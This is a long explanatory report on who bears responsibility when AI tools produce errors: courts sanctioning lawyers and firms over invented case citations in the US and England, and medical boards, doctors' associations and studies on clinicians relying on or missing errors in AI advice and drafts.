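A signature identifies one lawyer, but four or five people at a large firm may handle a brief before it is signed. Any of them could look up the cases, but each can assume that someone else has. Since 2025, judges have had to decide how far responsibility extends beyond the signer to the firm, supervisors and even opposing lawyers.

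### Two American rulings on law firms

In May 2025, lawyers from Butler Snow, a large firm, filed two motions containing five false citations. They were defending Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system, against a lawsuit by Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in the state. The US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), written by Judge Anna Manasco, describes how the citations got in. William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without looking them up, and returned one draft at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. Cranford checked the grammar, signed the motions and filed them. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion and approved the second within about fifteen minutes of receiving it.

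Looking up five citations would have taken about as long. Cranford said he did not normally check citations that his supervisors added, and Lunsford said he would not have expected Cranford to. The partners usually took their citations from the group's earlier briefs, so those cases were very likely to be real. Butler Snow later paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from these lawyers' cases since April 2023, which found no other invented case. Leaving the partners' citations unchecked seems to have worked well enough until one partner got his from a chatbot instead.

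Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about hallucinations in June 2023. Anyone who wanted to use a chatbot for research needed written permission from the head of their practice group and had to check the results in full. Reeves admitted breaking this policy. But practice group leaders did not need permission, and the firm had no rule about whose names should appear on a filing. Its general counsel told Manasco that the firm needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify whatever they sign, even if a senior colleague sent it.

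Butler Snow (2025) accepted in its response to the court that a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' Rule 11 violations, and asked for sanctions that matched each person's role. Manasco released the firm altogether. Both motions concerned disputes over the exchange of evidence before trial, to which Rule 11 does not apply, so she had to rely on the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, which requires bad faith or its equivalent. She found that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent such errors, but that Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford had shown a disregard for the truth that amounted to bad faith.

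She removed the three lawyers from the case, referred them to the state bar and publicly reprimanded them. They also had to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She did not punish two other lawyers whose names were on the motions, because they had not worked on them. *Reasonable or Overreach?*, an article from the electronic-evidence organisation EDRM, questions whether these penalties went too far and argues that a more proportionate approach would still deter lawyers.

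The policy protected the firm but made Reeves's position worse, because Manasco counted it against him that he had ignored the firm's warnings and controls. She blamed two partners as well as the most junior of the three lawyers, and criticised Lunsford for not requiring anyone on the team he led to check. She treated the group's habits as his failing rather than the firm's, although the firm had let its partners run their groups that way.

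Two days before Cranford filed the first motion, a California ruling had put the cost on the firms. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, was handling a dispute over documents in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025). Jackie Lacey, the customer, had lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to write an outline and emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning the AI. He assumed that whoever drafted the brief would check the citations, while the K&L Gates associate who drafted it assumed that Ellis George already had. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

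Wilner looked up the cases and asked the lawyers about the two he could not confirm. K&L Gates sent a revised brief the same day. It left out those two citations but still contained about six other AI errors, and the covering email did not mention AI. Wilner thought this was perhaps the worst part. He struck out the briefs, refused to order State Farm to hand over the documents Lacey wanted, and told the two firms to pay $31,100 between them, most of it for his time on the problem. He called it a "collective debacle" but punished none of the individuals, because they had admitted their mistakes fully and sincerely. Lacey did not have to pay anything, but she lost the dispute over the documents through no fault of her own.

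K&L Gates argued that it should not be sanctioned. It had strict rules on generative AI and blocked its lawyers from using the tools until they completed training. None of its lawyers on the case had used AI for the brief, and the firm had neither signed nor filed it. Wilner held the firm responsible anyway, because its lawyers had not checked the research they received and had missed the chance to correct it. A firm's ban on AI tools doesn't stop another firm from emailing it a false citation. Looking up all 27 citations, at three minutes each, would have taken about 80 minutes and caught the invented cases wherever they came from. The lawyers told Wilner they had been exploring "time-saving methods during a period of constrained resources".

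### Does a written policy protect the firm?

A written policy helped to move the blame from the firm to individuals in Alabama but made no difference in California. Manasco examined the firm's conduct separately from that of its lawyers, whereas Wilner considered the lawyers' conduct collectively and attributed it to their firms. Manasco's ruling is a weak precedent for other firms with policies, because if the motions had been more ordinary, Rule 11 would have required her to hold Butler Snow jointly responsible unless the circumstances were exceptional.

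A firm that expects to be treated like Butler Snow has a reason to write a policy and send out reminders, which is cheap, and to leave the checking to individuals. A firm that expects to be treated like K&L Gates has more reason to check every brief before it goes out. But the sums are small for a large firm. Suppose a firm files 1,000 briefs a year and a full check costs it $450 a brief, or $450,000 in total. It would have to pay a penalty the size of Lacey's more than 14 times a year before the checks paid for themselves. (The calculation changes if clients pay for the checking.)

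The other consequences of getting caught probably matter more. Butler Snow had 28 lawyers from another firm review its old filings, and it promised not to charge the state of Alabama for any of the work the errors had caused. Losing the state as a client would have cost more, but at the hearing the state attorney general's office said Lunsford remained its counsel of choice. Butler Snow also promised a new procedure under which someone confirms that each citation in a court filing exists, is accurate and is relevant. This procedure comes much closer to making people check than the firm's 2023 email did.

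Both large firms had AI policies, and both had to correct filings. A bankruptcy judge has since reprimanded a former lawyer at another large firm, Gordon Rees, for misleading and invented citations. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* reports that the other parties and the court had repeatedly pointed out flaws in the client's arguments and sources. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) describes the penalties a Pennsylvania judge gave two lawyers. He ordered one to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers as a "lesson".

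### The English court looks at supervisors

English judges have gone further in examining what the people in charge did. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases in which lawyers had submitted false citations to a court.

Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council, in north London, to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not a priority. Haringey Law Centre, a small charity, took his case and instructed Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister. In her written legal argument, she cited five cases that do not exist and stated that the council had to provide housing during a review, although the law only allows it to.

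The council's solicitor wrote in February 2025 that he could not find the cases, and two weeks later that they did not exist. The law centre asked Forey for copies several times but never received any. In March it sent a reply drafted by Forey, which described the problem as "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain it. Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor in charge, had approved the draft after asking only that "me" and "I" be changed to "we". A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

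Two High Court judges then considered whether anyone should face proceedings for contempt of court, which can lead to prison. Forey denied using AI for her research, though she said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The judges thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt. But they decided not to start proceedings, partly because a case against Forey alone could not cover the people who had trained her, supervised her, allocated her work and approved her progress. Forey said that nobody had checked any of her written work during the second half of her training, when she had a very busy practice. Her chambers, the group of barristers she worked with, disputed her claim that she had been poorly supervised.

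The judges referred Forey to her regulator and asked it to look into how she had been supervised as well as her own conduct. They also referred Amadigwe to his regulator over his response to the council's letters and what he had done to make sure Forey was competent for the work. They accepted that the law centre was overstretched, but noted that legal aid had paid for both the solicitor and the barrister.

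Forey does not meet the definition of a scapegoat on these facts. She could have searched for the cases for free on the National Archives website, and the judges thought that a lack of textbooks or paid databases would excuse her only slightly. The law centre's paralegal, Sunnelah Hussain, came closer. She had sent the March email, so the judge who ordered the payments had reason to think she had written it. She was cleared only because Ayinde gave up his right to keep his lawyers' communications confidential. Their internal emails and notes then showed that she had repeatedly asked for the cases, passed everything on to Amadigwe or Forey and done as she was told. The High Court found that she was not at fault in any way.

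In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank. A judge found that his side had submitted 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. It had attributed one of the invented decisions to the judge herself. Al-Haroun had done the research with AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, had relied on it without checking. Al-Haroun accepted responsibility and tried to clear Hussain. The High Court still held Hussain responsible, because lawyers must check the material they put before a court, no matter who found it. It referred Hussain and his firm to their regulator.

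British lawyers already had plenty of guidance when these errors occurred. The solicitors' regulator had warned about hallucinations in November 2023, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, had told its members in January 2024 to verify AI output. The High Court concluded that publishing guidance "on its own is insufficient". It called on heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that every lawyer understands and complies with their duties when using AI. It warned that in future cases of this kind, judges would ask whether these leaders had done so.

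By that standard, Butler Snow's 2023 email might not have been enough. The standard is also vague, since the judges did not say which measures would be sufficient or what would happen to a managing partner who had taken none. Amadigwe responded with one practical measure. The law centre had never checked citations supplied by barristers, and he has now told his staff to check all of them. This takes time at a charity with few staff and many cases, but it doesn't depend on anybody admitting to having used AI.

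### What has changed in England since

The High Court sent its judgment to the professional bodies and asked them to consider urgently what else they should do. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, had already agreed in January 2025 to examine whether lawyers' use of AI to prepare court documents needed new rules, according to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. It published an interim report in February 2026.

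Most respondents to the Civil Justice Council's consultation thought lawyers' existing duties were enough for the arguments they draft themselves, according to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*. Respondents were more worried about witness statements, because an AI tool could reshape or embellish what a witness remembers.

In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council recommended that the court be told when AI has helped to prepare a witness statement or an expert's report, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the Council wants a new practice direction, a document that supplements the rules of court. The Council's interim proposals, in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*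 (2026), exempted minor uses such as transcription and spell checking.

A declaration might have helped in Al-Haroun's case, where many of the false citations were in witness statements, if the new rules covered such statements. It would not have helped with Forey's invented cases, which were in a legal argument. From a declaration, a court also learns only that somebody used AI, and would have to ask separately whether anybody checked the result. The High Court's demand that leaders take practical measures is aimed more directly at checking, but so far it is backed only by a warning in a judgment.

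### Local counsel and the other side

American courts disagree about whether to sanction local counsel. The Delaware judge spared one who said he had received the brief at the last minute. But Manasco's order cites a Florida case, *Versant Funding v. Teras*, in which the court sanctioned local counsel who had taken no part in the drafting, because he had filed the document without making sure the citation was accurate. It also cites a Wyoming case, *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, in which the court sanctioned lawyers who had not received the motions before a colleague filed them, because they had let him sign for them.

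Leniency towards a lawyer who had no time to check a brief seems fair, but it could make late drafts more common, because a lead lawyer who sends a brief an hour before the deadline knows that the local colleague has an excuse. The Florida approach gives local counsel a reason to insist on seeing the brief earlier or to refuse to file it, though this works only if they can risk annoying the firm that brings them work.

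Some judges now also expect lawyers to catch the other side's false citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025. The court fined one side's lawyer $10,000 for invented cases and quotations. It also refused to award legal fees to the other side, partly because that side's lawyers had not reported the false citations and seemed to have learned of them only from the court. Two months later a Minnesota judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations to cases that did not exist. The judge held that lawyers must do a basic check of each other's cases, but did not sanction the lawyer because he had cited no false cases himself. A federal court in Mississippi and the federal appeals court in Chicago have criticised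 lawyers for similar failures.

The harshest result came in March 2026, in a dispute between two former partners over custody of their dog. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that cited the same cases. The trial court adopted it. Torres appealed because the court had relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that he had lost the right to challenge it, because his own lawyer had written the order without verifying the citations. Torres therefore lost the appeal over cases that he had probably never seen and that two lawyers and a judge had each had a chance to look up.

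Courts have good practical reasons to expect opponents to check. Opponents should already be reading the other side's main cases to answer them, and they benefit from finding a fake one. They spotted the false citations in both *Johnson v. Dunn* and Ayinde's case. Under the checking formula, a lawyer who knows that opponents will look up every case has more reason to check first, because the chance of getting caught is higher. Refusing to award fees, as in *Noland*, gives opponents a reason to look without treating them as wrongdoers.

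Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope". Rule 11 covers what a lawyer presents to the court, and these lawyers have presented nothing false. Checking the other side's brief also costs their clients money, although the clients had no say in how it was written. And lawyers can't always check in time. In *Lacey*, both sides filed their briefs on the same day, so Wilner was the first person outside the two firms who could have noticed the errors.

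### When judges and government lawyers make the error

Judges have made similar mistakes. In the summer of 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew or replaced orders that contained serious errors. They explained in letters, which Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, that an intern for Neals had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy, and that a law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. In both cases the court had published the document before the usual review.

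In their letters, both judges traced the error to a junior member of staff, but the intern and the clerk had no power to issue an order. The judges were responsible for the most important failure, the missing review. Neals put his policy in writing, while Wingate added a second independent review and told staff to attach printed copies of the cases they cited. Wingate's change is more useful because a clerk can't print a case that does not exist. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so neither could be fined under it as a lawyer might be for the same mistake.

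The office that administers the federal courts issued interim guidance on AI at the end of July 2025. The guidance says that people who use AI are accountable for the resulting work and should verify what the AI produces. It also advises against delegating judges' core functions to AI, and leaves more detailed rules to individual courts. The guidance largely follows the user-responsibility rule, and in a judge's office the user is often a clerk or an intern on a short placement.

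The Justice Department has also begun to judge its own lawyers' use of AI. In November 2026 its internal ethics office published anonymous summaries of two cases, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg Law. In one, a lawyer used AI to draft a court filing that contained invented quotations, then misled the court about it. The office found that the lawyer broke the rules knowingly and intentionally. Bloomberg Law noted that the summary matched the case of a government lawyer in North Carolina who lost his job in March and later received a formal reprimand from a judge.

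The second lawyer had uploaded documents to a public AI program, in breach of a protective order and the department's rules. The office called this reckless. Checking the output would not have helped, because the upload itself was the breach. A department can make such uploads harder by blocking public chatbots on its computers and providing an approved one.

The ethics office passed both cases to a unit that can recommend action by state bars, so the lawyers could eventually lose their licences. Both findings concern the individuals who used AI. A fuller inquiry would also cover who supervised the North Carolina brief and whether anyone else read it before it was filed. The High Court asked Forey's regulator to look into questions like these in Forey's case.

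## Medical boards, doctors' associations and liability for AI advice

American medical regulators hold doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI, even though a doctor may have no definite way to check its advice. When software recommends a drug or marks a shadow on a scan, the doctor may wait months to learn whether it was right, whereas a lawyer can find out within minutes whether a case exists. More than 80% of American doctors used AI at work in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, according to *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026).

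### What the state boards expect

State medical boards license American doctors and can revoke their licences. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents these boards, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under this guidance, a doctor who "chooses to use AI" accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. A doctor who follows a recommendation should be able to give a reason. Without one, the treatment may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. A doctor who departs from a recommendation should write down why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly.

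This is process accountability, since the doctor answers for the reasoning as well as the result. It suits medicine fairly well, because a patient's outcome doesn't always show whether the doctor made a good decision. But a doctor can type "agree with AI, fits the symptoms" in a few seconds without thinking about the case.

Some tools are too complex for anyone to understand how they work. The Federation doesn't want to ban them, because they may help patients. It expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output, and to explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. The interpretation may be little more than a plausible guess. Explaining the decision is realistic, because a doctor can justify a treatment from the patient's symptoms and test results.

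Doctors also still have a duty to review records that AI helps to create, including the draft clinical notes that AI scribes produce from recorded consultations. Boards already discipline doctors for poor record-keeping, which was the basis for 6% of their disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019.

The Federation also says that hospitals, insurers and anyone else who selects a tool should train doctors to use it, give them reports on its performance and review it regularly. Developers should protect patients' data, design products that a board can audit, and help doctors know when and how to use them. But boards regulate "only the licensed physicians that use those tools", in the Federation's words. A board can discipline a doctor for accepting a bad recommendation, but it generally has no power over a hospital that never gave the doctor the performance reports.

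The Federation is now revisiting the subject through a workgroup, announced on 19 May 2026 in *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, that is due to produce a report and recommendations or model guidelines. The FSMB says the group will concentrate on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no supervision by a doctor, and will also examine tools that health systems build into their workflows. By early December, the FSMB had apparently published neither the report nor any guidelines.

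Others want the boards to move faster. In July, 11 organisations asked the Federation to urge boards to oppose prescription-renewing AI systems until somebody has reviewed their safety and legality. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) cites Utah, where a state office was going ahead with a pilot although the state's medical licensing board had called for it to be suspended. If software renews a prescription without a doctor, there is no user to hold responsible under the 2024 guidance.

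### Faulted for following, faulted for refusing

Patients can also sue. A patient claiming malpractice must show that the doctor's treatment fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. The standard of care is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) examined what this means for AI advice in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. Gerke later advised the committee behind the Federation's guidance. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 10 milligrams and the software recommends 30. A doctor who gives 30 and harms the patient is probably liable, because 30 is not the usual dose. A doctor who gives 10 is probably safe, even if this patient needed 30. If the software recommends the usual 10 and the doctor gives 30, the doctor is again at risk of liability, and there is now a record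 that the software gave better advice. The safest course for doctors is to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of its value.

In *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, the American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, expects each specialty to include AI in its standard of care as the tools improve. A doctor who relied on personal judgement alone might then face a claim for not using AI. Until then, there is no clear legal standard for how far a doctor may rely on an AI diagnosis. Doctors also risk a claim if they choose a tool badly, for instance by using one on a kind of patient it wasn't designed for.

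### How mock jurors judge radiologists

American juries decide many of these cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave about 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who accepted or rejected AI advice on a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice. Doctors who gave standard care after rejecting unusual AI advice got no similar benefit from rejecting it.

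In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,300 adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and whose patient was suing. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

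| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how rarely it misses | 34% | 56% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI flagged it, and participants learned how often it raises false alarms | 49% | 73% |

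When the radiologist overruled a correct AI warning, the share of participants who held the radiologist liable was 17 percentage points higher in one story and 14 in the other than when no AI was used. If the AI also missed the problem, that did not reliably protect the radiologist unless participants knew the AI's error rate. Telling participants about false alarms helped the radiologist a lot in the brain bleed story but only a little in the cancer one.

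The participants read short summaries at home, heard no expert witnesses and didn't deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages probably don't predict real verdicts. Every summary also involved a missed illness, so the results don't show how people would judge a radiologist who followed a false alarm.

Still, a radiologist who believed these figures would have a strong reason to accept the AI's warnings. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, and ten contain a bleed. A radiologist who acts on all 100 never has to explain to a jury why they overruled a warning, but 90 patients get follow-up they didn't need. An intelligence analyst who fears missing a weapons programme has much the same incentive to accept warnings.

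In *Calibrating AI Reliance*, Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025) argue more broadly that people expect doctors to know, almost every time, when to trust an AI system and when to override it. Doctors act on false alarms if they trust the system too much and miss real illness if they trust it too little. Patil and colleagues call this a superhuman dilemma and want health organisations to share the work, for example through checklists and practice in simulations.

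The law requires reasonable care, not perfection. But a jury judges whether the radiologist met that standard after learning that the patient had a bleed. The radiologist had to assess the warning without knowing this, when it was one of many and perhaps most were false.

### The doctors' association wants others to share the liability

The American Medical Association (AMA) thinks liability should fall on whoever is best able to know an AI system's risks and prevent the harm. This resembles an old idea in the economics of law, that the party who can avoid an accident most cheaply should pay for it. For a tool that makes diagnoses by itself, the AMA thinks that party is the developer, who should accept liability and carry insurance. Under the AMA's 2024 policy, anyone who imposes or enforces a gag clause (a contract term that stops people discussing a product's faults) should also be liable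 for any harm. The AMA thinks doctors should not be liable for a tool's performance when they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety.

The AMA does accept that doctors are responsible for selecting and using tools appropriately, and it says AI should not generate records or messages on a doctor's behalf without the doctor's consent and final review. The AMA and the Federation therefore disagree fairly little about clinical notes, which the doctor can compare with what happened in the room, but they disagree more about advice that depends on training data and software the doctor can't inspect.

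The AMA argued this more strongly in a late 2026 brief, which Vaidya (2026) describes in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The brief gives doctors, developers and health organisations distinct duties, and argues that doctors can't be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. It also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such a clause makes one party to a contract cover the other's losses, so a vendor could use it to pass the cost of its product's errors to a hospital or medical practice.

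In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. One of the AMA's reasons, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), is that a system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor might have no way to check the data it used.

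The AMA is a lobby for doctors, and its proposals would benefit them. The AMA announced that its delegates had adopted policies in June 2026 that keep AI under doctors' oversight, and five months later it asked for doctors to be protected when that oversight fails. The two positions are compatible if oversight means control of the patient's treatment, because a doctor can control treatment without controlling how a company built the software. They are harder to defend if the protection also covers a doctor who could have caught the error by looking at the patient's chart.

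A liability shield for doctors also helps patients only if someone else pays for the harm. Bettelheim cites a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If a statute had protected the doctors too, the family might have had nobody to sue. The AMA's proposals for developer liability and compulsory insurance would close that gap, but a legislature could pass the shield without them.

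The shield would also lead a self-interested doctor to check less, because it lowers L in the checking formula, the doctor's own loss from an uncaught error. Much depends on the words "as intended". If a tool's instructions required the doctor to compare its advice with the latest test results, only doctors who did so would be protected. Vendors would then have a reason to write instructions that no busy doctor could follow.

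Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are increasingly holding the companies responsible and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible".

### A federal rule on bias and state laws on review

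One federal rule already makes organisations examine their tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US health department applied it to "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI systems and paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

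The rule binds hospitals, insurers and medical practices that take federal money, including most doctors who run their own practice and treat Medicare or Medicaid patients. For an employed doctor, the duty falls mainly on the employer. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but strongly opposed the new liability for doctors. In a brief on state policy, the AMA (2024) notes that the regulator refused to make developers share that liability.

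Employers are much better placed than individual doctors to look for bias in an AI tool. Suppose a tool misses 10% of heart attacks in men and 20% in women. A doctor who sees 30 heart attacks in each sex would expect the tool to miss three in men and six in women, a difference that could easily be chance. A hospital with records of 3,000 heart attacks in each sex would expect 300 and 600 misses, a difference very unlikely to be chance.

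In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider 2024 rule that extended it to gender identity. The ruling did not affect the section on decision tools.

States have concentrated on review by clinicians. In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 1188, which lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review all the records the AI creates to the Texas Medical Board's standard. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The law doesn't set aside time for the review. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends two minutes reviewing each note would need 40 minutes a day. Studies of AI drafts have found that doctors miss some errors even when they review the drafts.

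Earlier bills in Louisiana and Georgia would have required providers to review health care decisions made with AI, and under Georgia's, the medical board could have disciplined doctors who didn't. Neither bill reached a floor vote, according to the AMA. California instead requires clinics that send AI-written messages about a patient's health to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has reviewed the message. This tells patients when nobody has checked a message, but a clinic can avoid the disclaimer with a very hasty review.

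### Britain, where the NHS usually pays

British doctors have a similar professional duty but much less financial exposure. The General Medical Council applies its ordinary standards to AI and holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using it. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. Clinicians must review a scribe's output before relying on it, but most of the guidance concerns the organisations that buy the product. These organisations must assess its clinical safety, train staff, monitor errors and agree with the supplier who is liable for what. NHS England warns that they may still be liable for claims that arise from using the product.

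If an NHS hospital doctor negligently harms a patient, the hospital trust pays the compensation through a scheme run by a public body, NHS Resolution. A similar scheme has covered general practitioners in England since April 2019. Neither scheme covers private work or the cost of a doctor's defence before the General Medical Council, so doctors usually buy separate cover for those.

The legal test is close to the American one. An English court asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported the decision, and whether that view is logically defensible. But an NHS doctor who approves a false note has little reason to fear the patient's damages claim and more reason to fear action against their licence. Liability protection of the kind the AMA wants would change little for that doctor. The trust already has a financial reason to choose a safe product, although a pooled scheme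 spreads the cost of each claim among many trusts.

### What counts as choosing to use AI

The Federation's phrase fits a doctor who subscribes to an AI scribe and can cancel next month, but not a doctor whose hospital builds AI into its record system. The AMA pointed out in 2024 that employed doctors may feel they have no choice in that case, and that doctors often don't know their record system includes AI.

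A hospital might install an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that its emergency doctors can't switch off. The Federation holds that a doctor cannot ignore a tool's result and must document how it affected the patient's care. If 40 alerts appear in a shift and each explanation takes two minutes, the doctor spends 80 minutes writing them. The hospital decides how sensitive the alert is and how many doctors work the shift, and both decisions affect whether those explanations mean anything.

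In another hospital, AI ranks patients by urgency before any doctor sees them. It misjudges one patient, who waits for hours. Bettelheim reports that legal and medical experts worry about this kind of error because it can happen without the attending doctor's knowledge. The doctor did not choose to use the AI and can't give a rationale for accepting a ranking they never saw.

A fair reading is that doctors choose to use AI when they know where an output came from, have real power to reject it, and act on it. The emergency doctor would then be responsible for treating a patient based on an alert, and the second hospital would be responsible for the queue. The first hospital would also be responsible for the number of alerts, since no doctor on the shift could change it.

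The AMA's 2024 wording left a similar gap. It said that anyone who mandates an AI system should take on the liability where the mandate "prevents mitigation of risk and harm". A hospital could reply that its doctors were always free to overrule the system, so the mandate prevented nothing. The November 2026 version, as Bettelheim describes it, is easier to apply because it makes hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible when the required use of a particular product leads to a harmful error. The AMA has also asked states to stop hospitals and insurers from making AI a condition of participation or payment, and to protect doctors who decline to use it while standards are unsettled.

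If a board disciplined a doctor who had no performance data, no time to examine the test results and no way to turn the tool off, and the hospital faced no consequence, the doctor would meet the definition of a scapegoat. A board could guard against this without any new law. Before judging the doctor, it could ask for the training and performance reports that the Federation already expects hospitals to provide, and count missing reports in the doctor's favour.

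## Whether clinicians catch errors in AI drafts and advice

In experiments, doctors have missed many errors in AI drafts and followed a good deal of wrong AI advice, although they ought to be among the best checkers of AI output. They have years of training, a mistake can kill somebody, and a medical board can take away their licence over something they approved.

### Faulty replies to patients

Many American patients message their doctors through secure websites called patient portals, and more than 100 health systems use AI to draft the replies. In a simulation published in 2025, researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to edit and "send". Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes serious errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled the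 name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports on 20 doctors who handled four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 of them missed each error. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. A doctor's edits therefore don't prove that the doctor checked the facts.

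The doctors could have caught the two most dangerous errors from the symptoms in the patients' messages. But that required working out what was wrong with the patient, and a fluent reply made it easy to skip that step. The researchers suspect that the 14 sound drafts also made the doctors less vigilant. Afterwards 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

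The simulation had no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies, so nobody knows how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis without a draft. The exact miss rate is also uncertain, because only 20 doctors from one region took part. But two thirds of them missed the error, and unless the sample was very unusual, the true rate is still high enough to be worrying.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors' uptake of AI drafts in live pilots was low, nearly all drafts needed editing and time savings were inconsistent. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock reports that a Dartmouth team analysed 146,000 real messages and found that AI drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included inaccurate medical details.

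Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) includes an estimate that better drafts could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. Researchers at New York University found that AI drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. At that rate, a doctor would have to answer about 180 messages to save an hour. Opening one patient's test results to check a draft could easily take more than 20 seconds.

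### Deliberately wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested how a chatbot's errors affect doctors' diagnoses. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o, since replaced by newer models) as well as their usual sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot.

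Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group had written them. Participants who had received sound suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those who had received some wrong ones averaged 73.3%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The second group received wrong suggestions on half of its cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases it affected.

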